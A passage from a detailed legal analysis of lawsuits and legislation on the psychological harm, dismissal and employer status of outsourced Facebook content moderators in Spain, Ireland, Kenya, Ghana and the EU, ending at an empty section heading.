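CCC told the Inspectorate that work on the high priority queue was voluntary, that only 5% of the content was sensitive and that psychologists were available around the clock. But it had never offered Leandro health checks, although it had tested his English, Portuguese, logic and knowledge of Portuguese politics before hiring him. By its own account, it first assessed the psychological risks of the job in September 2020, sixteen months after he fell ill. A court deciding whether CCC was negligent would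 have to weigh these facts, but Fuertes Bertolin needed them only to establish the cause of his illness. He declined to decide whether Leandro was permanently unable to work, which requires a separate claim.

Francesc Feliu, Leandro's lawyer, said that no Spanish court had previously attributed a moderator's sick leave to the job, according to Insurance Journal's *Spanish Court Rules Facebook Moderator Suffered Work-Related Mental Trauma* (2024). Telus said it would appeal, which would take the case to Catalonia's high court. Meta declined to comment because it was not a party to the case. Even if the judgment stands, it does not bind the judges who hear other moderators' claims.

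### Claims against Meta in Spain

In July 2025, months after CCC dismissed about 2,000 people, 344 Barcelona moderators filed claims against CCC, Telus and Meta. They want up to €100,000 each, or €34.4 million in total. Their lawyer, Robert Castro, accuses the companies of "absolutely negligent conduct", as Catalan News' *Hundreds of Facebook moderators in Barcelona file complaints* (2025) reports. The moderators also allege discrimination, saying Meta treated its own employees in Ireland better.

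The claims allege a serious breach of contract, which is easier to argue against CCC than against Meta because the moderators' employment contracts were with CCC. To hold Meta liable, the moderators could try to show that CCC had unlawfully supplied their labour to Meta, or that Meta shared responsibility for their safety. Spanish courts can hold a client liable for harm to a contractor's workers, but this is most straightforward when the workers are on the client's premises. A moderator who reviewed TikTok videos for Majorel in Barcelona has brought a similar complaint, and says that Majorel hid how extreme the work would be (Catalan News, 2025).

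Moderators have also filed a criminal complaint against the contractor and Meta. Spanish law makes it a crime to seriously endanger workers' health by breaking safety rules and failing to provide the means to work safely, and gross negligence can be enough. If a company breaks the rules, the managers responsible face the penalties, which can include prison. Injured workers can usually seek damages in the same proceedings, but prosecutors must prove guilt to a much higher standard than Leandro had to meet. A judge who accepts a complaint only opens an investigation, and no verdict on this one had been reported by December 2026.

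### Why moderators sue in Dublin

European Union jurisdiction rules generally allow a claimant to sue a company in the EU country where it is based. Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so it cannot argue there that it has no presence in the country, as it does in Nairobi. A moderator who won in Dublin would also be less likely to have to collect the money abroad.

Chris Gray, who had moderated Facebook posts in Dublin, brought the first Irish case in the High Court. The Irish Times' *Facebook facing up to 12 lawsuits over ‘disturbing content’* reports that he sued both Facebook Ireland and the vendor, CPL Solutions. Irish law has no exclusivity bar, so he could seek damages from the vendor too. Suing both also makes it harder for either to blame a company that is not in court.

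Moderators from other countries tried the same approach. One from Barcelona sued Facebook and CCC in Dublin, according to Business Post's *Facebook moderators from across Europe bring first legal actions*. By April 2025 there were about 30 cases, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook content moderators cannot sue for psychological injuries in Ireland, court rules* (2025). Twenty had another defendant in Ireland, and about a third had one abroad.

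### Duties and defences

An Irish employer must take reasonable care to provide a safe system of work. The moderators say the vendors exposed them to harmful content without adequate support. They argue that Meta is also liable because it had "unique and comprehensive" control over the system of work, a phrase that Echo Live's *Online 'content moderators' sue Facebook over exposure to graphic content* reports from one of the German cases. This resembles the American argument about retained control, and Meta can reply, as in Kenya, that it was only buying a service.

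The companies deny the claims. Each moderator will have to prove a recognised psychiatric illness and show that the defendant should have foreseen it and that reasonable precautions would probably have prevented or reduced it. Irish judges have drawn on *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), an English case about stress at work. The judges in *Hatton* said that no job is intrinsically dangerous to mental health, that an employer can usually assume workers can cope with normal pressure, and that an employer offering confidential counselling is unlikely to be negligent.

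All three points favour the companies, but the workers in *Hatton* were teachers, an administrator and a factory worker, whose jobs did not involve watching killings. A later English decision held that counselling does not automatically discharge the employer's duty. Moderators could also cite *Kozarov* (2022), in which Australia's highest court ruled in favour of a lawyer who developed PTSD while prosecuting sexual offences. The court held that the nature of her work should have alerted her employer to the risk. English and Australian decisions do not bind Irish courts, but an Irish judge may follow them.

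A signed warning does not by itself defeat a negligence claim in Ireland. Under the Civil Liability Act 1961, a claimant's consent to a risk is a defence only if the claimant agreed to give up the legal right to sue. In 2020 The Verge reported that Accenture had asked YouTube moderators in Texas to sign a statement acknowledging that the work could cause PTSD. Signing a statement like this does not give up the right to sue, and the statement shows that the company foresaw the illness. It could still help the company argue that it had told moderators how to get help, or that a moderator who ignored this advice was partly responsible.

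A confidentiality agreement does not prevent a moderator from suing, and an Irish judge can order a company to disclose confidential documents. But the agreement can discourage a moderator from telling a doctor about the job, as in Kenya. Irish law generally gives people two years to claim from when they knew, or should have known, that they had a significant injury and who might be responsible. A moderator who stays silent past that deadline could lose the case for that reason alone.

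### What the High Court has decided

To test the jurisdiction question, the court chose cases brought by two men who had worked for CCC in Essen, Germany, and a woman who had worked for CCC in Barcelona. All three had sued both CCC and Meta in 2022. EU rules let a claimant add a foreign company to a case against a local one if the claims are so closely connected that separate trials could produce irreconcilable judgments. The moderators argued that Meta was the "anchor defendant" that allowed them to sue CCC in Dublin.

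The moderators first asked for the contracts between CCC and Meta. Justice Conleth Bradley refused because he did not think he needed the documents to decide on jurisdiction, according to The Irish Times' *Court refuses to direct document sharing in three cases* (2024). On 11 April 2025, he ruled in the High Court's *Yasar -v- CCC Essen Digital GMBH & Anor* (2025) that the moderators could not sue the CCC companies in Ireland.

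Bradley read the exception narrowly. According to Casemine's *Strict Interpretation of Article 8(1) Brussels I (recast)*, CCC owed the moderators an employer's duties under German or Spanish law, while the claim against Meta rested on a separate duty of care. Different findings about the two companies would therefore not contradict each other in the sense the EU rules require. The Barcelona moderator, Kyra Senen, had the further problem that her employment contract gave the Spanish courts exclusive jurisdiction, according to Decisis' *Claims against content moderation contractors dismissed due to lack of jurisdiction*.

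The moderators also argued that their applications to the Personal Injuries Assessment Board gave the Irish courts priority. Most injury claimants in Ireland must apply to this state body before they sue. Bradley held that a case begins only when the claimant files it in court.

Only the CCC companies had challenged jurisdiction, and Casemine reports that the court kept its jurisdiction over Meta. The moderators can therefore still pursue Meta in Dublin, although the Irish Times headline makes the ruling sound like the end of the three cases. They would have to sue CCC in Germany or Spain. The ruling puts them at a practical disadvantage, because each company can now blame the other in its absence.

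In May 2025 Bradley ordered the moderators to pay CCC's costs of the jurisdiction dispute, but suspended payment if they appealed, according to Casemine's *Immediate Costs Awards under Order 99, Rule 2(5)*. They had to immediately pay the costs of a late request to adjourn. The jurisdiction ruling does not bind the other 27 or so cases, and it has little bearing on those against Irish vendors. Reports of the 2025 rulings mention no settlement or trial judgment in any of the Irish cases, including Gray's.

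### Cause and fault

| | Spanish social security claim | Spanish claim for damages | Irish negligence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the worker prove? | The job was the exclusive cause of the illness | The illness came from the work; the companies responsible for safety must then prove that they took precautions | The defendant's carelessness caused or contributed to a foreseeable illness |
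| Who pays? | Usually an insurer, plus the employer if there is a surcharge | The employer and any other company responsible | Any defendant found negligent |
| Can the worker claim against Meta? | Not for ordinary sick pay | Yes, if Meta shared responsibility for safety | Yes, if its control over the work gave it a duty of care |

Leandro did not have to prove negligence, but he had to meet a stricter test of causation than a claimant in Ireland would. An Irish claimant can meet the test by showing that a company's negligence contributed to an illness with several causes. A moderator with a history of anxiety might therefore fail to have an illness recognised as a work accident in Spain but still win damages from Meta in Ireland.

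A Spanish decision on sick leave would not bind Meta in an Irish court, because Meta would not have taken part in the case. The evidence behind it could still be useful, especially the medical records and the Inspectorate's findings. An Irish judge would need to know which company made each decision about the moderators' work. If Meta required moderators to watch every scene in full several times, that would support a claim against Meta. If CCC added the requirement to protect its accuracy scores, that would be a reason to sue CCC in Spain.

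## Statutes that assign responsibility in advance

Judges in Nairobi, San Francisco and Dublin have had to decide, years after moderators fell ill, which company was responsible for their working conditions. A legislature can assign that responsibility in advance. Kenya's parliament is considering a bill that would make the vendor responsible for its workers' claims. France, Germany and the European Union have instead put duties on large companies that buy from others, although a worker in Kenya could seldom use those laws to get compensation.

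### What the Kenyan bill would change

Clauses 10 to 12 of the Senate of Kenya's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), known as Senate Bill 51, deal with outsourced work. Most of the bill concerns foreign investment, land, housing and counterfeit goods.

Clause 11 would add a section 5A to the Employment Act. A "business process outsourcing" company, the usual Kenyan term for a firm such as Sama, would "be responsible for any claim raised by an employee" over the employment contract. It could not argue in its defence "that it was not in fact the beneficiary of the services". It would also have to make sure its workers had the tools they needed, even if someone else owned the tools.

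Section 5A would bar a vendor that withholds a moderator's last month of wages from arguing that Meta should pay because Meta benefited from the work. That argument is already weak, because a company that signs an employment contract owes the wages whoever benefits. Sama accepted in the mass dismissal case that it was the moderators' employer, so the section would have given them little they did not already have.

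Clause 10 would rewrite the Act's definition of an employer. It would omit public bodies, companies and factors, and add that the work can take place "remotely or on site". Kenyan law generally treats companies as persons, so the shorter list probably changes nothing. The definition would keep the wording on contracts of service and agents, which matters most in the dispute with Meta, so moderators could still argue that Meta employed them through Sama.

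The new definition of an employee may be more important. It adds anyone who "performs his duties remotely or on-site" within an outsourcing arrangement, and the added words do not mention wages. Read literally, they could make a freelancer who labels data for a vendor an employee. But an employer would still be someone who had entered into a contract of service, so the freelancer might legally be an employee without having an employer.

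The bill defines outsourcing as the transfer of an organisation's "recurring internal activities and decision rights" to another company. That definition fits payroll better than content moderation, because a client that writes every content rule has kept many of the decision rights. A developer that orders a single batch of labels may also not be transferring a recurring activity. A vendor could use either point to argue that section 5A does not apply to it. The section also covers providers of an "information technology enabled service". The bill does not define that term, but it would probably include most moderation and labelling firms.

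Clause 12 would put the new definitions of employer and employee into Kenya's workplace safety law and extend "workplace" to remote locations. This would help someone who labels violent images at home. It would give less support to the argument, accepted by Justice Ongaya in 2023, that Meta occupied a digital workspace, because "location" suggests the room where the worker sits.

### Two readings of section 5A

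Supporters present the section as a protection for workers. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* quotes the part about responsibility for claims and suggests that the bill could curb exploitation. A commercial lawyer told the site that such rigid liability might discourage outsourcing companies from operating in Kenya. TechCabal traces the bill to the September 2024 appeal judgment, which it says allowed workers to sue outsourcing firms locally, but that judgment was about Meta, and workers could already sue Sama's Kenyan company in Kenya.

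The bill's sponsor, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot, defended it on similar grounds. According to Kenyans.co.ke, he said the worker's agreement is with the outsourcing company, so Kenyan law applies to any dispute. He also suggested tightening the bill's wording to hold these companies to a higher standard.

Critics think the bill's real purpose is to protect the client. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, said the bill "grants immunity to tech companies" (Nation, *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*, 2025). She agrees that the law needs updating for gig and platform work, but says the bill protects companies at workers' expense.

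Clauses 10 to 12 make the vendor responsible, but not solely responsible. They contain no immunity and do not forbid claims against anyone else. The table compares a moderator's current position with the position if section 5A became law as published.

| Claim | Now | Under section 5A |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid wages, from the vendor | The vendor owes them under the contract | The same, and the vendor cannot argue that the client got the benefit |
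| Unpaid wages, from the client | Possible if the client was also an employer | Still possible, but the client has a new argument against it |
| Benefits under the Work Injury Benefits Act | The employer or its insurer pays | No change, because the bill does not amend that Act |
| Negligence, against the client | Possible if the client was not the employer | No change, because the claim does not depend on a contract of service |
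| Constitutional petition against the client | Possible without a contract | No change, because an ordinary statute cannot remove a constitutional right |

The client's new argument would be that Parliament considered outsourcing and chose the vendor to answer for claims on the employment contract. Section 5A calls the client a "third beneficiary" of the employee's services, which suggests that Parliament did not think of it as an employer. The duty to supply tools would also help the client. Ongaya relied heavily on Meta's ownership of the moderation software when he called Meta the primary employer. If the law provides for vendors to supply tools that belong to their clients, a client's ownership of the software looks like an ordinary feature of outsourcing.

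Moderators could reasonably reply that courts do not usually infer that a legislature has abolished a claim when the statute does not say so. The bill would also keep the rule that an employer's agent is also an employer, which assumes that a worker can have more than one. A judge could therefore hold the vendor responsible under section 5A and still find that Meta was an employer. The bill does not give clients immunity, as its critics claim it does, but they are right that it would make one of the moderators' arguments harder to win. Adding a sentence stating that section 5A does not limit anyone else's liability would solve this problem.

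Even if supporters read Section 5A correctly, the defendant it guarantees might be unable to pay a judgment, as Sama may now be. The section would not require vendors to hold insurance or clients to guarantee payment.

### The president's promise and the other bill

In December 2024 President William Ruto told a town hall meeting in Nairobi that outsourcing companies had faced "real trouble" in court. He said Sama had planned to move to Uganda, and that he had changed the law so that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", Nation reported. Senate Bill 51 would expressly make companies like Sama answer claims, so his description is a poor one, but it explains why workers distrust the bill.

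Parliament had not changed the law in that way either. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Ruto spoke on 9 December. Two days later he signed National Assembly Bill 49 of 2024, a different bill with the same title as Senate Bill 51. It became the *Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (Kenya Law, 2024) and took effect on 27 December. Senate Bill 51 had not yet had its first reading.

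The shared title still causes mistakes. *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) describes the pending bill as mainly about banking, microfinance and industrial regulation. That description fits the Act that Ruto signed, but Senate Bill 51 as published amends no banking law.

The Senate gave Bill 51 its first reading on 18 March 2025, its second on 29 May and its third on 7 August, according to *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), a page from Mzalendo, a Kenyan group that monitors parliament. Workers' groups say that they asked in March to address the Senate and sent four memoranda in April, but that senators adopted none of their proposals. They also complain that the second reading took place without a committee report.

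The wording quoted here is from the bill as the government printer published it in November 2024, and the Senate may have amended it before the final vote. Later descriptions suggest that the labour clauses survived in much the same form. Workers were still objecting to clauses 10, 11 and 12 in July 2026, and the National Assembly's majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, described clause 10 in terms that match the published text. But neither account gives the exact wording of section 5A, on which the dispute about client liability depends.

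### The challenge in court and the debate in the Assembly

After the Senate vote, a group of tech workers asked the High Court to stop the National Assembly from considering the bill. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported 35 petitioners, while Kipruto reported 36. They argued that the Senate had denied the public the proper chance to take part that Kenya's constitution requires. They also alleged that Meta and Sama had lobbied for the bill after Meta lost its appeal in September 2024.

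The claim about lobbying has some support. Cheruiyot himself said that the outsourcing clause came from the trade ministry on behalf of companies in the sector, as part of a set of changes that "the industry is asking us to review". His statement shows that outsourcing companies influenced the bill, but not that Meta asked for section 5A. A company seeking to protect clients could have asked for much clearer wording.

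Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition in June 2026. He held that it was premature because a bill before the National Assembly is not yet a law that anyone can challenge, Kipruto reports. The judge therefore did not decide whether the Senate had consulted the public properly. If the bill passes, the workers can raise that objection again, and Kenyan courts can strike down an Act that Parliament passed without adequate public participation.

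On 30 June 2026 a member of the National Assembly said that debate on the bill had been adjourned to the next sitting, according to Mzalendo's *Hansard Summary* (2026). Ichung'wah told members that the Employment Act dates from a time when workers had appointment letters and a physical office, and that remote workers do not necessarily need either, allAfrica reported. Clause 10 would leave in place the Act's requirement for a written contract when a job lasts three months or more, which helps outsourced workers because the contract is often their best evidence of who hired them.

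In July the bill was at its second reading, and the Assembly was due to resume the debate on the 28th. Wycliffe Alutalala, an Uber driver who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement, wanted members to amend clause 10 so that people hired online would count as employees, not independent contractors. If the Assembly amends the bill, it has to go back to the Senate. It becomes law only after both houses agree on a text and the president signs it.

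### European laws that reach the buyer

Due diligence laws require a large company to look for serious risks to people in its business and among its suppliers, and to act on what it finds. A company can breach such a law even if it does not employ the workers at risk, so outsourcing the work to a vendor does not exempt it.

| | France, duty of vigilance | Germany, supply chain act | EU due diligence directive, as amended in 2026 |
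|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies? | Those based in France with at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, including subsidiaries | Those with a head office or registered branch in Germany and at least 1,000 employees there | EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Which harms? | Serious harm to human rights, health and safety, or the environment | Listed risks, including forced labour, unsafe work and unequal pay | Breaches of listed rights, including fair wages and safe working conditions, and some environmental harm |
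| Which suppliers? | Those with an established business relationship | Direct suppliers, and others once the company has solid evidence of a possible breach | Suppliers at any level, starting with the most serious risks |
| Who enforces it? | Anyone with a legitimate interest, through a court in Paris | A federal agency, which can impose fines | National authorities, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
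| Can the worker claim damages? | Yes, if proper vigilance would have prevented the harm | Not for a breach of the act itself | Only if national law allows it |
| Does it cover Meta? | No, because Meta is not based in France | Only a German company or branch that is large enough | Yes, from July 2029 |

France's 2017 law comes closest to giving an injured worker a claim. A covered company must publish and carry out a vigilance plan that maps its risks, assesses its suppliers and provides a way to report problems. If it does not, a union or another interested party can give it three months' notice and then ask a court to order it to comply. A victim can sue separately for damages under ordinary French negligence law, but must prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm.

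France's duty of vigilance law covers Teleperformance, one of the largest vendors, but not Meta. Teleperformance, a Paris company with several hundred thousand employees, bought Majorel in 2023. Its duty extends to companies it controls, so it includes the treatment of moderators in Majorel's offices abroad. In 2019, the union federation UNI Global Union and the French legal group Sherpa sent Teleperformance a formal notice complaining that its vigilance plan did not deal properly with workers' rights in several countries.

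A moderator employed by a Teleperformance subsidiary in Nairobi might therefore have an untested claim against the parent company, which has far more money than the local employer. European courts normally apply the law of the country where the harm occurred, so Teleperformance could argue that Kenyan law governs the claim. The moderator would have to persuade the court that the duty of vigilance is important enough to apply anyway.

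French judges have also been cautious about telling companies what to do. When a union sued the French postal company La Poste, a Paris court ordered better risk mapping and supplier checks in December 2023 but refused to impose the specific protective measures the union wanted. An appeal court upheld the order in June 2025. A moderators' union could probably get a company to list traumatic content as a risk in its plan more easily than it could get a court to limit exposure to four hours a day.

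Germany's law describes the hazards of moderation more precisely. Its list of risks includes failing to prevent excessive physical and mental fatigue caused by poorly organised working hours and breaks, if that failure violates the safety law of the place where people work. A client that set a target of 1,000 posts a day would have trouble ignoring this risk. But the act states that a breach creates no civil liability. It lets German unions and campaign groups sue on a worker's behalf, so the worker doesn't have to run a lawsuit from abroad, but the worker still needs a claim under some other law.

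An American client can also avoid the German act through how it arranges its contracts. A German subsidiary with 1,000 employees has to examine its own suppliers, but not a vendor in Nairobi that its parent or Irish sister company hired. A bill that the German cabinet approved in September 2025 ends the act's annual reports and limits fines to serious breaches, but keeps the duty to prevent harm.

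The EU directive is the only law of the three that clearly covers large American clients. It applies to foreign companies with an EU turnover above €1.5 billion, wherever their offices are. Meta earns tens of billions of dollars a year in Europe, far above that threshold, and an AI developer such as OpenAI would be covered once it passed the same mark. Accenture would be covered as an EU company because its parent is incorporated in Ireland. The directive extends to suppliers involved in developing a company's product or service, which is a reasonable description of people who label training data.

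Lawmakers weakened the directive before it took effect. The 2024 version covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €450 million in EU turnover. It also required every member state to let victims claim damages from a company that intentionally or negligently failed to carry out its duties, and to apply that rule even when foreign law would otherwise govern the case. Amendments adopted in February 2026 raised the thresholds, removed the common liability rule and postponed compliance until July 2029.

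If a moderator became ill in Nairobi in 2030 while reviewing posts for Meta, she or her union could complain to Meta through a procedure that the directive requires, and could send evidence to the national authority that supervises the company. The authority could investigate and order Meta to change its practices. To get compensation, she would have to bring an ordinary claim, which a court in Dublin would probably decide under Kenyan law. The directive could still help her, because the risk assessments it requires of Meta would show what the company knew about the danger.

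The fines could nevertheless affect how much the client spends on prevention. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $6 billion, roughly 30 times what the older group of moderators in Nairobi is claiming. The money would go to the state, not the workers, but the risk of a fine gives a company a reason to reduce exposure even if none of its vendor's workers ever manages to sue. The strength of that reason will depend on whether the authorities choose to investigate moderation when they also have mines and clothing factories to investigate.

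### The ILO's platform convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. Its annual conference decided in June 2025 that a new standard on platform work should consist of a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation. It scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026.

The draft concerned digital labour platforms, such as Uber, Remotasks and Outlier, which use automated systems to organise or arrange paid work. Facebook is a platform in the everyday sense, but it does not normally sell its users' labour, and Sama hired its moderators under employment contracts. The standard is therefore likely to help freelance data workers more than moderators in a vendor's office. The draft covered platform workers whether or not they counted as employees, so freelancers could claim at least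 some of its protections without first proving that they were employees.

An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Member states must submit a newly adopted convention to their legislature or other competent authority, but they do not have to ratify it. Under Kenya's constitution, a ratified treaty becomes part of Kenyan law, so ratification could give Kenyan workers provisions to rely on in court. The United States has ratified very few ILO conventions and seems unlikely to ratify this one.

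### The moderators' protocols

Moderators' unions have written more specific rules. In April 2025, unions from several countries formed the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi, with support from UNI Global Union. Two months later, the alliance published protocols for safe moderation, calling for limits on exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas, and mental health support that continues after the job ends. It also called for living wages, the right to organise, and protection for migrant workers.

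The protocols address the right subjects. Ending a quota or limiting exposure addresses a hazard the client can control, whereas most vendors' promises concern counselling after the exposure. But the protocols are demands, and they bind only companies that agree to them. A moderator could cite them in a negligence case as evidence of reasonable precautions. A judge would probably give them less weight than the industry guide in Selena Scola's case against Facebook, because Facebook had helped create the group that wrote that guide.

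A vendor could make the protocols binding by putting them in a collective agreement, but it could not keep a promise to limit exposure if the client's software kept sending the same posts at the same speed. The client would need to sign as well. The clothing industry offers a precedent. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed an agreement with unions that required independent inspections and made the brands ensure that their suppliers could afford the repairs. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and did so twice. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

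A similar agreement for moderation could require Meta to pay for shorter shifts and let a union enforce that promise without proof that Meta was an employer. It would be harder to negotiate because the harm to moderators is far less visible than the Rana Plaza collapse, which put brands under intense public pressure. A client could also respond to higher costs by moving the work to another vendor or replacing moderators with AI. The Bangladesh agreement partly addressed this problem by committing brands to keep buying from the country for at least two years.

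## When the client ends the contract

Clients that buy moderation seldom promise to keep buying it, unlike the clothing brands in Bangladesh. When a client ends a contract, the vendor has no other use for the workers and declares them redundant. The posts still need moderating, so the client sends them to another vendor, often in another country, or leaves more of them to software. The old vendor still owes its former staff severance and any damages a court awards, but it has lost the income that would have paid for them.

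### Kenya's redundancy rules

Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act requires an employer to tell the labour office, and either the worker or the worker's union, why it plans to cut jobs and how many. The employer must give this notice at least a month before the jobs end. The Act sets this deadline only for union members, but Kenya's Court of Appeal extended it to everyone else in *Thomas De La Rue v Omutelema* (2013). When choosing whom to dismiss, the employer must consider workers' seniority, skill, ability and reliability. It must give each dismissed worker a month's notice or a month's pay instead, pay for unused leave, and severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed year.

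A moderator who earned 60,000 shillings a month for four years would receive 120,000 shillings in severance. If a court found the dismissal unfair, it could also award up to twelve months' pay, or 720,000 shillings. Most of what the moderator could receive therefore depends on whether the employer had a genuine reason and followed the procedure.

Kenyan judges have recently looked more closely at redundancy notices and employers' reasons for redundancies. In September 2025 the labour court held that a notice must identify the departments or roles affected, and that the employer needs evidence for its reasons, according to EY's *Kenya court emphasizes that employers must justify restructuring in terminating affected employees* (2026). In June 2026 the same court ordered Nokia's Kenyan company to pay a former employee 9.8 million shillings, about $76,000. TechCabal's *Kenya court says restructuring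 alone cannot justify layoffs, raising startup risks* reports that employers must now prove that a real operational change made the role unnecessary. A vendor that has lost its only client for a service can prove this fairly easily with the client's termination letter.

Kenya's employment legislation does not automatically transfer workers to a new vendor when the work moves, so the vendor can choose whether to hire them. European Union law does transfer employment contracts when a business changes hands and keeps its identity. In labour-intensive services, however, a change of contractor may count as a transfer only if the new contractor takes on a major part of the old workforce, so a contractor can avoid the rule by hiring very few of those workers. Britain closed this gap by applying its rules to changes of contractor regardless of how many workers the new contractor hires. Under a rule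 like Britain's, the moderators whom Sama dismissed in 2023 could have claimed jobs with Majorel on their existing terms.

If the old vendor becomes insolvent, Kenyan law ranks unpaid wages and redundancy pay ahead of ordinary debts, up to 200,000 shillings a worker. That would cover the severance in the example. Damages for illness and most of an award for unfair dismissal would rank with the vendor's ordinary debts. These limits could soon affect Sama's former staff if the liquidation that Perrigo reported in November 2026 includes Sama's Kenyan company.

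### Sama leaves moderation

Sama told its moderators at a meeting on 10 January 2023 that their jobs would end on 28 February, and later extended the date to 31 March. This gave them 80 days' warning, well over the legal minimum, although they argued that the letters were termination letters and not proper notices. Sama offered the statutory severance, an extra month's pay, a flight home for foreigners and a year of counselling, according to the sworn statements in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023).

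The two sides disagree about whether Sama consulted anyone. Sama said it held four meetings and invited staff to suggest alternatives on feedback forms. The moderators said Sama used the meetings only to announce decisions, and would pay them only if they signed a promise not to criticise the company.

Sama also gave different reasons to different people. It told staff that it had decided to focus on labelling images for computer vision, but told Nairobi's labour office that it had lost its service contracts. It told the moderators that the extra month would give them time to prepare, but later told the court that Meta had asked for it. Both reasons for closing could be true if Sama and Meta each wanted the contract to end, but the inconsistency makes it harder for Sama to prove a genuine reason.

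The moderators call the redundancy a reprisal for Motaung's lawsuit of May 2022. They say that after it was filed, Sama left vacancies unfilled, let contracts expire and offered some people only month-to-month renewals. A vendor quietly winding down an unprofitable or embarrassing service would do the same. Messages between Meta and Sama from 2022 might settle whether the redundancy was a reprisal. In April 2026 the labour court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to answer questions about her sworn statement, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators say she misleadingly claimed in the statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them.

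### The alleged blacklist

Majorel was already preparing to take over. The moderators say Meta gave it the contract on condition that it not hire anyone who had worked through Sama, because Sama's workers had learned about their rights. Some said Majorel told them this was why it had rejected them. Majorel replied that it alone chose its recruits, that it had found qualified people across Africa, and that it had nothing to do with Motaung's case.

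The documents in the 2023 ruling do not prove the claim. Mahlet Yilma Lemma, the Ethiopian moderator whose evidence featured in the case, produced an email from Majorel, but Majorel pointed out that the email only acknowledged her application. Better evidence would be the number of Sama moderators who applied and the number Majorel hired. If dozens of experienced Amharic speakers applied but Majorel hired only beginners, the company would need a good explanation.

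A blacklist would not clearly break Kenya's employment legislation. The Employment Act forbids rejecting an applicant on grounds such as sex, nationality and disability, but its list of grounds does not include a previous employer. The moderators rely instead on the constitution's broader ban on discrimination. If Meta did impose the condition, that would also be evidence that Meta controlled who got the jobs, which would help the moderators argue that Meta was their employer.

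### Two workforces and no work

On 20 March 2023 Justice Nderi temporarily stopped the dismissals. He also barred Meta from using Majorel or anyone else for the work that Sama's moderators did for eastern and southern Africa, as The Standard's *Court stops mass layoff of Facebook moderators* reported. Justice Ongaya's orders in June continued both restrictions and also barred Majorel from rejecting qualified people for having worked through Sama. In effect, his orders gave the moderators some of the protection of a British-style transfer rule, until the Court of Appeal set his ruling aside in September 2024.

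The orders did not restore Sama's moderation contract, and Sama put its moderators on leave. It estimated that keeping them until the end of April 2023 would cost 22.9 million shillings, or about 88,000 for each of the 260 moderators. Majorel said it had spent about 200 million shillings on recruitment, relocation, offices and equipment by March, but the judge noted that it had attached no documents to support the figure.

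Majorel had 230 recruits waiting, many of them foreigners, according to Business Daily's *Court dismisses contempt charges against Facebook owner Mark Zuckerberg*. Majorel's lawyer told the appeal judges in Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) that it had made more than 200 staff redundant in December 2023 because of the court orders. An attempt to save one group's jobs may therefore have led to job losses in another group.

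The moderators said they had stopped receiving pay. Muthoni reports that Sama said it was still paying people with current contracts and that the others' contracts had expired. This answer is weak for the period after 2 June, because Ongaya had extended any contract that would expire before the trial.

The moderators asked the court to hold the companies in contempt, which means punishing them for disobeying the order against dismissal. On 7 December 2023 Nderi refused. He accepted that Sama had to balance obeying the order against staying in business, and he found no proof that Meta or Majorel had wilfully disobeyed it. But he also described indefinite paid leave for lack of work as "a constructive termination", Business Daily reports. The two findings are compatible because contempt requires deliberate disobedience, while a dismissal can be unlawful even if the employer meant to obey the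 law.

The moderators therefore lost the contempt application but not the redundancy case. Nderi said the outsourcing firms would still have to prove at trial that they had a valid reason for the leave and had followed a fair procedure. Sama welcomed the ruling and said it remained open to "an amicable solution", according to SowetanLIVE (2023). Such orders have a practical weakness, because a vendor forbidden to dismiss people still needs money to pay them, and Meta could say that it had no employment contracts to honour.

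### The work in Ghana

By 2025 Majorel was employing moderators for Meta in Accra, Ghana's capital. In April that year the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that the site employed about 150 people. Moderators described depression, anxiety, insomnia and drug use, which they blamed on the job. One man from East Africa said the company ended his contract after he attempted suicide. Foxglove and a Ghanaian law firm, Agency Seven Seven, were preparing two cases, one over psychological harm and one over the man's dismissal.

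Teleperformance, which owns Majorel, said it employed licensed psychologists and told applicants about the content before hiring them. Meta said its contracts required counselling, training and pay above the local industry standard, and that confidentiality agreements did not stop moderators from talking to doctors or counsellors. Moderators in Accra may have understood this, but some in Nairobi thought they could not tell a therapist what they had seen.

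The moderators reported a base wage of about 1,300 cedis a month and a maximum of about 4,900 with bonuses. Ghana's minimum wage was then about 540 cedis a month, so their pay ranged from about two and a half to nine times the minimum. Teleperformance put local moderators' pay at about ten times the minimum, including allowances, which is close to the moderators' maximum. The important disagreement is whether the additional pay depends on performance, as the moderators said, or comes automatically, as Teleperformance said. If it depends on performance, moderators have a strong reason to skip breaks, because slowing down could cost them most of a month's income.

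The Kenyan court orders may have encouraged the move to Ghana. Majorel's lawyer complained that the orders stopped the company from moderating for 25 other countries as well as Kenya. A Kenyan court would have had trouble enforcing them against a separate company in Accra. Meta could also have chosen Ghana for its wages or its supply of English speakers.

If Meta leaves Accra too, the workers will have somewhat more warning. Ghana's Labour Act requires an employer planning redundancies to inform the chief labour officer and any union at least three months ahead. But the Act leaves the amount of redundancy pay to negotiation and makes the old employer responsible for paying it.

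### Three other withdrawals

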